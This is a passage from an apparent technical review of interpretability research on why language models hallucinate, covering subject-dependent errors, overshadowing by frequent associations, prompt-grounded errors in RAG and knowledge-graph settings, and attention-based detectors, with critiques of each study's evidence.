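| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 | 14 |

These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, which is the average for correct answers. Some correct answers must fall below that average, and would have been classed as unassociated if they had been wrong. A lower cut-off would move errors from the unassociated group to the associated one. Because the associated group contains only errors that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, it is a clear sample of subject-dependent errors but a poor estimate of how common they are.

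### What these errors share with correct answers

Cheang and colleagues then compared the three groups at each step of recall. The table gives their main results for LLaMA-3-8B. The silhouette score measures how cleanly two groups of vectors separate. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when the groups overlap.

| Measurement | Correct | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of subject vectors in the middle layers, relative to correct answers | 1 | close to 1 | about 0.95 |
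| Average cosine similarity of last-token vectors within the group, layer 25 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| Silhouette score against correct answers, last token | – | 0.002 | 0.397 |
| Share of answers about the least-viewed subjects (%) | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| Share of answers about the most-viewed subjects (%) | 52 | 14 | 34 |

The similarity figures fit the three-step description of recall. All prompts about fathers, for example, end in the same words, so their last-token vectors have a similarity of about 0.9 in the early layers. Information about each subject then arrives and pushes the vectors apart. In unassociated hallucinations, less of this information arrives and the vectors remain more alike. The model also spreads its probability over more possible answers in unassociated hallucinations, while in correct answers and associated hallucinations it concentrates on a few.

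Attention also carries about as much information from the subject to the last token in associated hallucinations as in correct answers, but this is unsurprising given how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They count two other experiments as independent support. In one they corrupted the vectors at the subject, and in the other they corrupted those at the last token. Both changes strongly affected the output in correct answers and in associated hallucinations.

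The subject-corruption experiment is less independent of the attention-blocking experiment than the paper suggests. A subject can influence the last token only through attention, so if blocking attention to the subject hardly changes an answer, corrupting the subject's vectors should also change it little. The last-token vectors also depend on that attention, so the similarities between them partly reflect how much information passed through it.

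The better evidence comes from measurements before that link, such as the length of the subject vectors, or from outside the model. Associated hallucinations, like correct answers, mostly concern people who are well known as measured by Wikipedia page views, which don't depend on the model's attention. Cheang and colleagues also measured how much the input at the subject overlaps with the main directions of the weight matrix in early MLP layers. The overlap was similar for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and lower for unassociated ones. They conclude that training had given the models well-developed representations of the people in the first two groups but not the third.

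This is good evidence that enrichment works normally in associated hallucinations, meaning that the model loads plenty of information about the subject. It does not show that the later selection also works normally. A model could load the same amount of information for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but use the relation properly only for the correct answers.

### Detectors and refusal training

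If associated hallucinations resemble correct answers internally, detectors should have trouble telling them apart. Cheang and colleagues trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, tested it on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. They also tested the probability of the answer, the subject's popularity, and agreement among five sampled answers as detectors. The table shows the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

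| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on last-token vectors | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on subject vectors | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

In Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.92 and 0.63. The paper gives conflicting Mistral values for the subject probe and for popularity, but both versions show a large difference between the two types of error.

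A score of 0.69 is poor for a detector, but its 95 per cent confidence interval (0.66 to 0.72) is entirely above chance. The last-token vectors therefore differ in some way between associated hallucinations and correct answers. The silhouette score misses this difference because it compares distances across the whole vector, and those distances mostly reflect which person the prompt is about. A probe can find one informative direction among thousands. That direction might reflect a disturbance in the selection step, or simply the type of question, if models get mothers' names wrong more often than birth dates. The claim that the two groups share one process holds for the broad pattern of information flow, but the probe results allow for a smaller difference.

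Refusal training gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its original answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82 per cent of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations before training. It declined only 28 per cent of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5 per cent it declined of those it had answered correctly.

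Training on the associated hallucinations themselves hardly helped. The model then declined 33 per cent of new questions of that type and 23.5 per cent of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues explain that the internal vectors in associated hallucinations vary with the subject and share no pattern that could trigger a refusal. They used a light form of fine-tuning, training small matrices added to the model for only one pass through the examples, so more training might raise these rates.

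### Strong associations can fill a knowledge gap

Cheang and colleagues' labels show whether a wrong answer depends on the subject, but not whether the model stores the right answer. Suppose a model was trained on many texts about a politician but none that mention his mother. When asked for her name, it may give his wife's. Blocking attention to the politician would change the output considerably, so the error would count as associated, even though the model lacks knowledge of his mother's name. Page views do not rule this out, because they measure a person's popularity, not how often texts mention his mother.

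Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) produced errors of this kind in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and trained small models on texts about half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise, the attribute was random. When ρ is high, a model can learn to associate a surname with a city, much as a reader might associate a name ending in "kov" with Russia.

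The models could not have stored facts about the people left out of training, but a strong association with the surname still made answers about them hard to distinguish from real knowledge. Some detectors worked well when ρ was zero, but all the methods Wang and colleagues compared, including a linear probe and several measures of uncertainty, became much less accurate as ρ rose. The same happened when they taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model.

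They also trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As ρ rose, the models refused less often, and larger models did no better. The test counts every answer about an unseen person as a failure, but when ρ is 0.9, a guess based on the surname would be right at least nine times in ten for the attributes tied to it, so some of these failures were sensible guesses. The models also became worse at recalling facts about people they had seen in training, which suggests that an association can interfere with learned knowledge.

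Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models, using questions from SimpleQA. They estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia:

J = articles that mention both the question's entities and the answer's / articles that mention either

The answer here is the one the model gave most often in ten attempts, whether right or wrong. When J was higher, the models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, reported more confidence and gave the same answer more consistently. In two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the highest J.

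The confidence figures are weak evidence about errors specifically. Correct answers should also appear in the same articles as the question's entities, so higher confidence at high J may partly reflect more correct answers. The fall in detection performance avoids this problem because detection is measured by comparing false answers with correct ones within each group.

In the invented data, the model cannot reliably give the right attribute because it lacks the knowledge, and it confidently gives a particular wrong one because of the association. An associated hallucination can therefore occur with or without a knowledge gap. To find out which errors in Cheang and colleagues' data involve a knowledge gap, researchers would have to test the same facts in other ways, such as by supplying the original context, as Calderon and colleagues did.

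The unassociated hallucinations are also a mixed group. Missing knowledge probably explains many of the errors about obscure people, but unassociated hallucinations also make up 34 per cent of the answers about the most-viewed subjects, or about 70 per cent of the errors about them. In some of these cases, the model may have learned the fact but failed to load or move it, so they would be a good place to look for flow breakdowns in ordinary questions. Others may involve well-known people whose parents hardly appear in any text.

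### How frequent facts displace rare ones

Three further studies support the idea that associations from training produce errors, and suggest when this happens. The main example in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a request for a famous singer in North Korea, which a model answers with "Kim Jong Un". "North Korea" is strongly associated with him, and the word "singer" has too little effect on the answer. The paper calls this overshadowing.

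To measure it, they trained models from scratch on statements built from random tokens. One set of statements was more common than another, and the two shared most of their tokens but led to different outputs. Their relative hallucination rate is

R = probability of the common output after a rare prompt / probability of the common output after a common prompt

R rose in proportion to the logarithm of each of three quantities: how many times more frequent the common statements were, how long the prompt was compared with its distinctive part, and how large the model was. Doubling the frequency ratio from 2:1 to 4:1 would therefore add as much to R as doubling it from 50:1 to 100:1. In the North Korea prompt, the distinctive part is "singer", which is one of seven tokens by the paper's count, so the length ratio is 7.

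Every statement in the training data was true, so the errors cannot come from copying false statements. The models also saw the rare statements in training but may not have learned them. R measures only the output, and a model might give the common output because it never stored the rare one.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that the model stores correct answers, using a method that needs no further training. It compares the next-token probabilities with and without selected prompt words, then increases the influence of those words on the answer. They report a gain of 27.9 per cent on their own overshadowing questions. Because the method adds no outside facts, at least some of the corrected answers must already have been available to the model, unless they were lucky guesses. The method also gained 13.1 per cent on MemoTrap and 18.3 per cent on NQ-Swap, which test whether a model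 follows its prompt when the prompt conflicts with what the model has learned.

In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked similar errors during training. They represented knowledge as a graph, a network of points joined by one-way links, and trained small models to write out paths through it. For instance, a path from John to Kim to Scott represents two facts that a model has to combine.

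In one experiment, the prompt listed the links that the model was allowed to use. Early in training, models often wrote paths with links that were in the full graph but not in the prompt, an error that Dai and colleagues call path reuse. With enough training data, the models later learned to use only the listed links, but with 0.1 per cent of the data, the errors persisted however long training continued.

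In a second experiment, the models had to recall paths from a graph of 1,000 points with none of its links given in the prompt. Accuracy rose to nearly perfect, then fell as training continued, from 0.97 to 0.85 for a graph with 50 communities (clusters of closely linked points). The models increasingly skipped intermediate points and jumped to points with many outgoing links, an error that Dai and colleagues call path compression. They propose that points that often appear near each other in the training paths become strongly associated, even without a direct link. Adding layers did not prevent the decline in accuracy.

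These results are hard to explain as a failure to learn the facts, because the models had produced nearly all the paths correctly at an earlier stage. But later training may have overwritten some of that knowledge, and the study did not examine which internal steps led to the errors. Its models were also far smaller than commercial ones, though the same kind of skipping appeared when Dai and colleagues rewrote the paths as short stories about people.

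Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, looked for competition between associations within a single run of a model. At the position where the answer forms, they used a form of the logit lens to list the most strongly favoured words in each layer. They then divided the words into those that fit the context and those that fit a rival reading, and calculated

CAS = alignment with words that fit the context / alignment with all listed words

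CAS stands for contextual alignment score, and alignment is the absolute cosine similarity between a word's output vector and the model's internal vector. In one example, the prompt clearly uses "bank" to mean a river bank. In Qwen3-0.6B, layer 15 still favoured words such as "river" and "water", but layers 23 and 27 favoured words such as "money" and "finance", and the model answered as if the prompt were about a financial bank.

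Across the test prompts, the final-layer score had a correlation of −0.863 with errors, so a lower score usually meant a wrong answer. The model calculates its output from the final-layer vector, and the score describes which words that same vector makes likely, so a close relationship is almost guaranteed whatever caused the error. The change between layers is more informative, because it suggests that the right reading was available at the answer position before the rival replaced it. Such an error is not a flow breakdown under the stricter definition.

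The evidence is also narrow, since the main tests used ambiguous words and four models with at most about a billion parameters each. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the rival readings to words that often occur together in training texts, as when a description of the entrepreneur Elon Ganor leads to "Elon Musk". They infer this from the words the models favour. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues support this explanation more firmly because they controlled the training data.

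### Failed selection or normal recall

Researchers disagree about how to classify errors where a strong association overrides a stored fact. Yu and colleagues would call "Chicago" an extraction failure if "Honolulu" ranked high enough at the subject, while Cheang and colleagues would call it an associated hallucination if the output depended strongly on "Obama". These criteria measure different things, as the table shows.

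| | The wrong answer depends strongly on the subject | The wrong answer depends weakly on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model stores the right answer | A stored fact loses to a stronger association | The model may have failed to load or move the fact |
| The model does not store the right answer | An association fills a knowledge gap | The model makes a generic guess |

Yu and colleagues' method tries to separate the rows, although a high rank at the subject is imperfect evidence that a fact is stored. Cheang and colleagues' method separates the columns. This difference partly explains why Yu and colleagues classify 78 per cent of Llama-2's errors as extraction failures, while Cheang and colleagues classify 16 per cent of LLaMA-3's errors as associated hallucinations. The studies also use different questions, and Cheang and colleagues removed relations in which the form of a name reveals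 the answer.

The two studies' real disagreement is about the top left cell, though they agree on much of the evidence there. Yu and colleagues measured the association between a subject and an answer by multiplying their starting vectors, before any layer had processed them. In extraction failures, the average was 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one. They infer that the upper attention heads failed to "offset" the wrong answer's stronger association. These averages also fit Cheang and colleagues' description, in which the heads pass on whatever has the strongest association. The wrong answer also had the stronger association in enrichment failures, at 0.81 compared with 0.47, so this imbalance alone does not indicate a fault in selection.

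In a simplified example, a model scores each city by adding the strength of its tie to Obama to its fit with "was born in". "Honolulu" gets 2 for the tie and 3 for the fit, for a total of 5, while "Chicago" gets 4.5 and 1, for a total of 5.5, so the model answers "Chicago". If 3 is the usual score for a city that fits the relation, recall worked normally and the tie to Chicago was too strong. If the usual score is 4, "Honolulu" would normally have won with 6, so something weakened the effect of the relation this time.

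Researchers could therefore distinguish the two descriptions by comparing how strongly the relation affects the model's processing in wrong and correct answers. They would first need questions whose answers the model is known to store because it gives them when the question is worded differently. They could then measure how strongly the relation affects the last token and the upper attention heads, and how far the wrong answer outscores other answers in the subject's vector.

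"Normal recall" is the better description if the relation has its usual effect and errors occur mainly where the wrong answer has an unusually large lead. If the relation has a weaker effect than it does in correct answers where a rival has a similar lead, selection has failed, and restoring the effect to its usual strength, without supplying the answer, should repair the error. A repair that works only at greater than usual strength would not distinguish the two explanations, because the stronger effect could also overcome a strong association in a model that was working normally. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Cheang and colleagues made this comparison.

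A simpler test needs only the model's output probabilities. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes removing one condition from the prompt and checking whether the probabilities change. If they stay nearly the same, another part of the prompt overshadowed that condition. In the Obama prompt, if removing "born" barely changes the probability of "Chicago", the relation had almost no influence on the answer, which would favour failed selection. If removing it makes "Chicago" more likely and "Honolulu" less likely, the relation did affect the output, but a stronger association outweighed it.

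The first result would also mean that some overshadowing errors fit the flow account better than their usual description suggests. The word "born" is in the prompt, as "singer" is in the North Korea example, so a missing fact about what the user asked cannot explain why the word didn't affect the answer. But the test would not show where the word's influence disappeared, or whether the model had ever learned to give it more weight.

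## Errors when the answer is in the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains the line "Conspiracy release_year 2001" and asks when the film *Conspiracy* came out. If the model answers "1999", a knowledge gap cannot be the cause, because the prompt supplied the year. Errors like this are promising for studying flow breakdowns because researchers only have to show that the model failed to use a line in the prompt, not that its weights store the fact.

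A flow breakdown is still only one possible cause. The weights may hold a different year that overrides the one in the prompt. The model may misread the prompt, for example by taking the year from the line about another film. If the prompt doesn't contain the year, the model's mistake was to answer instead of abstaining.

Override is the hardest of these to distinguish from a flow breakdown because both can produce the same output. In an override, "2001" reaches the last token but a stored "1999" outweighs it, much as "Chicago" can outweigh "Honolulu". In a flow breakdown, "2001" never reaches the last token, and the weights supply "1999" instead.

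If the model still says "1999" when asked again without the line, the wrong year probably comes from its weights, but this doesn't show whether "2001" reached the point where the model produces its answer. Asking about invented films would rule out a stored release year, but the title could still suggest a year through general associations. What the model has learned does seem to override the prompt in some cases. Zhang and colleagues' method of strengthening selected prompt words improved results on NQ-Swap, where the prompt contradicts what the model has learned, so those words had too little influence on some answers before.

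### Graphs and tables written out as text

In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 questions about films to Llama-2-7B. Each prompt included up to 20 lines from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. They chose the lines so that the answer was always among them. They counted a response as a hallucination if its wording overlapped too little with the correct answer.

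They wanted to know whether the model looked at the right lines and whether its internal vectors reflected them. For the first question they calculated

SSR = average of (attention to the core lines − attention to the rest of the input)

over all layers, attention heads and answer tokens. SSR stands for structural shortcut reliance and ranges from −1 to 1. The core lines are those on the shortest path through the graph from the question's subject to the correct answer. For the second question they calculated

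SAS = average over answer tokens of the highest cosine similarity between the token's vector and any supporting line

SAS stands for semantic alignment score. The supporting lines are the core lines and their neighbours in the graph. The answer token's vector comes from the second-to-last layer.

Hallucinated answers had a higher SSR and a lower SAS on average. Li and colleagues conclude that attention concentrates on shortcuts and that the feed-forward layers fail to ground the answer in the supplied facts, so the model falls back on its stored knowledge. The differences are statistically significant but small. The correlation with correctness was 0.05 for SSR and 0.15 for SAS in absolute value, so each measure alone explains at most about 2 per cent of the variation in correctness.

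The two measures are more informative together. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated answers after Li and colleagues grouped the responses by whether each measure was high or low. It covers questions that need two links in the graph and 2,000 questions about tables, which they rewrote as similar lines.

| Attention to core lines (SSR) | Alignment with supporting lines (SAS) | Graph, one link | Graph, two links | Tables |
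|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0 | 14.8 | 80.9 |
| High | High | 9.5 | 36.4 | 84.1 |
| High | Low | 10.9 | 54.4 | 85.9 |
| Low | Low | 22.2 | 18.4 | 87.5 |

At any level of attention, errors were more common when alignment was low. This supports Li and colleagues' view that alignment is the steadier signal, though the difference ranged from less than 2 percentage points to 18. Errors did not vary consistently with attention. High attention to the core lines was associated with two to three times as many errors on two-link questions, but half as many on one-link questions with low alignment.

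The word "shortcut" is also misleading for the simplest questions. If someone asks when *Conspiracy* came out, the core line is "Conspiracy release_year 2001", so a model that attends to it is attending to the line that contains the answer. For these questions, low attention to the core lines would be a better sign of a flow breakdown, and the high error rate in the last row is consistent with that. But the group with low attention and high alignment had the fewest errors, so the model can evidently answer well without concentrating on those lines.

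The errors on table questions look more like a lack of skill. Llama-2-7B got more than 80 per cent of these questions wrong regardless of its attention and alignment. It may have received the relevant cells but been unable to work out which one answered the question. *Physics of Language Models* reported a similar failure in models that were given three birth years in the prompt and could not reliably pick the right one.

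SAS doesn't show that the feed-forward layers are at fault, because it uses a vector from the residual stream, which combines attention and feed-forward outputs. It also doesn't show where a wrong answer came from. A vector for "1999" may differ from the vector for a line about 2001 because the answer is wrong, whatever caused the error. Li and colleagues report checks against simple word overlap, but a low score still can't distinguish a stored year from a misread one.

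Li and colleagues also report a similar relationship between the two measures in newer Qwen3 models and on three-link questions. A classifier trained on both scores reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, finding the core lines requires the correct answer, so nobody could calculate the scores in this form without already knowing it. The researchers did not change anything inside the model to test their explanation, and they describe their analysis as observational.

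### What attention reads and feed-forward layers add

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the prompt often contains the answer. The model can state a fact correctly but cite the wrong document. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly states an adult dose of 100 mg but cites a document that gives 10 mg.

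Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote reports, each based on 15 documents, with a numbered source after each statement. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged whether the cited document supported the statement. On a sample of 100 judgements, its agreement with two human assessors averaged 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It marked 93 of the 3B model's 301 citations and 107 of the 8B model's 572 as false.

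Dassen and colleagues measured what attention and the MLP layers added to the residual stream at each citation number. The table compares the values for correct and false citations.

| Measurement at the citation number | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the citation's vector and the document text it attends to | Higher | Inconsistent |
| Attention to the first token of the prompt | Higher | Higher |
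| Length of the vector that the MLP layer adds | Higher | Higher |
| Similarity in direction between the attention and MLP outputs | Higher | Lower with the best classifier |

The second measurement involves the first token, to which many attention heads give a large share of their attention. Researchers call this an attention sink. Dassen and colleagues suggest that it helps a model combine information from a long prompt.

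In 2024, Sun and colleagues published ReDeEP, a detection method that separates a model's use of the prompt from its use of stored knowledge. They attributed hallucinations in RAG mainly to over-reliance on stored knowledge. Dassen and colleagues' third measurement led them to a conflicting view. They treat the size of the MLP output as a measure of stored knowledge, and since it was larger for correct citations, they conclude that stored knowledge helps the model cite correctly. They describe false citations as a failure to coordinate stored knowledge with information from the prompt.

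They also criticise ReDeEP's measurements. Its score for use of the prompt includes the instructions and the attention sink as well as the documents, and its score for stored knowledge depends on the logit lens, which they consider unreliable. Detectors based on their own four scores did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.715 for the 3B model and 0.737 for the 8B model. The paper's headline improvement of 37.5 per cent compares 0.737 with the 0.536 that ReDeEP's scores reached with the same type of classifier. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its words reached 0.671.

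The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. ReDeEP examined statements that contradict or misrepresent the documents, which a stored fact can produce. But a stored fact cannot supply a citation number, because training cannot teach a model that the dose appears in document 1 of a new prompt. Strong recall could therefore help with citations and still cause false statements elsewhere.

A large MLP output is also doubtful evidence of strong recall. An MLP layer processes everything in the vector it receives, including information that attention has just brought in from the documents. If attention brings in clear evidence for document 1, the MLP layer may produce a large output in response without adding any stored fact. A larger MLP output for correct citations would then indicate good information flow, whereas the label "parametric force" suggests recall of stored knowledge.

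Dassen and colleagues attribute the differences between the two models to size. But they used all the attention heads and layers for the 3B model and only the most predictive quarter for the 8B model, which may explain part of the differences. They also count a citation as false whenever its document doesn't support the statement, even if none of the other 14 documents does either. The false citations therefore include cases where no correct citation was available and the model should have left the statement out.

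An experiment can separate the two kinds of component more directly than measuring their size can. *DUD* (2026) uses activation patching, which adds noise to the input and then restores the output of either an attention part or an MLP layer from the undisturbed run. This gives causal evidence about the components, but the same caution applies to what they contain, because the MLP layer had already received information from the prompt in the undisturbed run. Restoring its output can therefore restore that information too.

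### Using the right part of the prompt

A more direct sign of a flow breakdown would be an answer that depends on the wrong words. In *Information Flow Reveals When to Trust Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace how much each token of the retrieved text contributes to the output across all layers. They then adjust the model's confidence using two properties of this trace. "Simulatability" is high when the tokens that contribute most are also the most relevant to the question, and "concentration" is high when a few tokens account for most of the contribution. Their method reached an average AUROC of 0.70, against 0.65 for the next best method.

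Their assumption about concentration seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who associate heavy attention to a few lines with errors. The type of question may explain the difference. A single passage can establish when a film came out, so focusing on it should help, but when a question combines several facts, the model can answer incorrectly if it neglects one of them. The two groups also measure different things, and a token can receive a lot of attention but contribute little to the output.

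Simulatability bears more directly on what caused an error, but low simulatability has several possible explanations. The model may have misinterpreted the question and looked for the wrong information, in which case information flowed correctly for that interpretation. Or the model may have used a stored answer, so the passage didn't affect the output.

The text a model writes also becomes part of its input. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues used attention and gradients to estimate how strongly each step in a model's long chain of reasoning depends on earlier steps. They report that shallow layers can focus so much on the current step that they barely use the earlier text, and that in deep layers the estimated dependence gradually weakens. If the model has already written down the result it needs, missing knowledge can't explain the error. But a weak link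 to an earlier step is harmless if the current step doesn't need it, so the test is again whether strengthening the link repairs the error.

### Going back and correcting one layer

Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) intervened in the model in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*. They tested models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Phi-3, LLaMA3 and Mistral families on HaluEval, a collection of question-answering, summarisation, dialogue and general tasks. ChatGPT labelled the answers.

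At each layer, their method finds the next word that the vector currently makes most likely and the closest alternatives, then keeps only the part of the vector that distinguishes between them. It records how far this part moves from one layer to the next and how sharply it changes direction. A small neural network trained on the labelled answers converts this record into a hallucination score. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.76 on question answering, depending on the model, but only from 0.52 to 0.58 on dialogue.

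The same network chooses where to intervene:

1. It identifies the token and layer that look most suspicious.
2. The model goes back to that token, discards the text after it and writes the rest again.
3. At the chosen layer only, the method shortens any unusually large movement and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

If d is the length of the movement and r is a typical length measured on the text before that point, the method multiplies the movement by

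λ = min(1, α · r / d)

where α is above 1 and sets how much larger than normal a movement may be. For example, if r is 2, α is 1.5 and d is 6, then λ is 0.5 and the method halves the movement.

Jeong and colleagues also tested which part of the procedure helps by either letting the model rewrite its answer with no internal change or applying the correction at a random layer. The table gives the percentage of answers labelled as hallucinations, averaged here over the five models.

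| Task | Original answers | Rewritten only | Corrected at a random layer | Corrected at the chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 14.4 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| General | 10.1 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Summarisation | 43.7 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 42.0 |
| Dialogue | 46.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 40.5 |

In question answering, rewriting alone produces more than half of the improvement, and a correction at a random layer produces about two thirds. This is probably because Jeong and colleagues treated only answers already labeled as hallucinations, so a second attempt could fix some by luck but could not spoil a correct answer.

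The choice of layer matters. Correcting the chosen layer gave the lowest rate in all 20 combinations of task and model, which is hard to explain by chance. This is causal evidence that something at those layers contributes to some of the errors. The method adds no outside facts, so the result also suggests that the models could have answered better with the information they already had.

However, the correction weakens an unusually large movement rather than restoring a missing signal, so the results aren't evidence of a flow breakdown. The movement could be a stored answer overriding the one from the prompt, which fits the results at least as well. The correction might also make some answers vaguer, which could remove a false statement without recovering the right one.

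The network's choice of layer is also weak evidence of what went wrong. For LLaMA3 on dialogue, the strongest signal was in the first layer in 87 per cent of the hallucinated answers, and the same pattern dominated in the answers without hallucinations. Yet LLaMA3 had the largest drop in dialogue errors, from 43.6 to 34.3 per cent. The correction therefore reduced errors even though the network had not identified a fault specific to the false answers.

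In practice the method would also alter many correct answers, because only about 14 per cent of the answers that the Phi-3 detector flagged on the general tasks were hallucinations. Testing the procedure on every flagged answer would show whether it corrects more answers than it spoils. To test for a flow breakdown, researchers could take the signal that carries the relevant passage to the answer position in a successful run and insert it into a failed run on the same prompt. As a control, they could insert an unrelated signal of equal strength.

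### When the prompt does not contain the answer

A model's internals can look similar when the prompt lacks the answer. In *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2025) studied questions that a supplied text may or may not answer. In one example, a fish called Asta and his friends find a message in a bottle. The text answers "What was the name of the fish?" but not "Were they excited?"

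The study builds on the idea of usable information. In ordinary information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original. A model that can't decrypt it can't use that information, so the usable amount is much smaller. For a given family of models V, the usable information that X provides about Y is

I(X → Y) = H(Y | nothing) − H(Y | X)

H is the average surprise, in bits, when a model from V predicts Y, calculated first without X and then with it. Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase as a model processes its input, because processing can make hidden patterns easier to use.

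Kim and colleagues apply this to every layer of an existing model. They use the logit lens to turn each layer's vectors into predictions, and measure how well these predict the words of the question q with and without the context c:

I(ℓ) = H(q | nothing, layer ℓ) − H(q | c, layer ℓ)

LI = sum of I(ℓ) over all layers

If a layer needs an average of 6 bits per word to predict the question without the story and 5 bits with it, that layer contributes 1 to the total. A negative contribution means the story made the question harder to predict. The contribution rises and falls from layer to layer, so Kim and colleagues argue that the final layer alone gives an incomplete measure.

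They tested Llama 3 and Phi-3 models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, half of them unanswerable. LI separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than the other methods tested, which included the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true and the variation in meaning among sampled answers. In a further test on SQuAD, LI classified 75 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 52 per cent for a probe on the last layer. When the prompt also asked whether the question was answerable, the figures were 76 and 59 per cent. On Natural Questions, LI's advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point.

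Some of their other results make the score harder to interpret. In a sample of 100 QuAC examples, answerable and unanswerable questions had almost the same average score (0.322 and 0.321) with the instruction "Is this question answerable?" The irrelevant instruction "Do you like your answer?" produced the largest difference, 0.184. Instructions also shifted the score far more than answerability did, since the score on QuAC was around −4 to −5 without any instruction.

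Kim and colleagues describe hallucination as a lack of usable information in the transmission between layers, but this misplaces the problem when a question is unanswerable. The story doesn't include whether Asta and his friends were excited, so no layer could have lost that information. The model presumably hasn't learned it elsewhere, so the case meets the definition of a knowledge gap. The false answer also requires a failure to abstain, because the model could have replied that the information isn't in the story.

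A high LI score seems to go with an appropriate response, whether or not the text contains an answer. When Kim and colleagues asked the model "Are you certain about the answer?", LI averaged 0.51 for unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined, the highest average, and 0.47 for questions that it answered correctly from the text. LI therefore doesn't simply measure how much of the answer is missing from the text.

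Only the answerable questions can provide evidence about information flow, because their answers are always in the text. On these questions, the LI score was also much lower for wrong answers, at 0.02 compared with 0.47. That would fit a flow breakdown, but LI measures how well the text helps the model predict the question, not the answer. A question phrased very differently from the text could have a low LI score and also be harder to understand, so the model might misread it even if all the relevant information reached the point where the answer formed.

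## Attention patterns as evidence of impaired information flow

For a text of 100 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B computes 1,024 tables of attention weights, one per attention head, each with up to 5,050 nonzero weights. Several research groups look for signs of hallucination in the overall pattern of these weights, without asking which words matter for the question. These groups make the most explicit case for the flow account because they interpret certain patterns as blocked or scattered information.

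### From attention weights to bottlenecks

A graph is a set of points joined by links. Researchers turn an attention table into a graph by treating each token as a point and each attention weight as the strength of a link. Because tokens attend to earlier tokens, information moves forwards through the text. In the Obama prompt, a head might link "of" to "Obama" with a weight of 0.7 and spread the remaining 0.3 among the other seven positions.

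Graph neural networks also pass information along the links of a graph, and researchers have studied for years how they lose it. The main problem is over-squashing, in which information from a rapidly growing number of nodes has to fit into a vector of fixed size, so some of it is distorted or lost. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) lists long distances between nodes and the shape of the graph as two known causes.

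Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, applied this idea to language models. They asked how much the final vector at the last token changes when the starting vector at position i changes slightly, and proved that

sensitivity to token i ≤ C · (sum, over all routes from i to the last token, of the product of the weights along the route)

C is a constant. A route takes one step per layer, and each step either stays at the same position or moves to a later one. In a five-token text and a three-layer model, 15 routes lead from the first token to the last position, but only one starts at the last token, because it can't move any later. Information near the end of a text therefore has fewer chances to be preserved, though models also learn to attend more to recent tokens.

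The formula sets an upper limit on a token's influence, so it can show that the influence is small but not that it is large. The proof also treats the attention weights as fixed, whereas in a real model they depend on the vectors.

To show that such losses occur in practice, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5, a commercial model from 2024, a long row of ones with a zero at the end and asked for the last digit. It began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first, or when the prompt included a hint that the digit was not necessarily a one. In the open model Gemma 7B, they compared the final vectors for two rows of ones that differed in length by one digit. At around 50 digits, the vectors were almost too similar to distinguish at the computer's numerical precision.

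The Gemini errors are good candidates for flow breakdowns. The zero is in the prompt, so there is no knowledge gap, and a hint that doesn't reveal the answer helps the model find it. But Barbero and colleagues tested copying and counting in long, repetitive texts, not factual recall, and a question about Obama's birthplace is short and has little repetition. They also left measuring over-squashing directly to future work, so later researchers have used simpler properties of the attention graph instead.

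### Eigenvalues and distances from the prompt

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, suggested that hallucinations may be related to a bottleneck that disturbs information flow. They based the idea on the Laplacian, a matrix whose eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how a matrix acts) can reveal bottlenecks in some kinds of graph. Their suggestion is more cautious than the hypothesis that Jalilifard and colleagues attribute to them.

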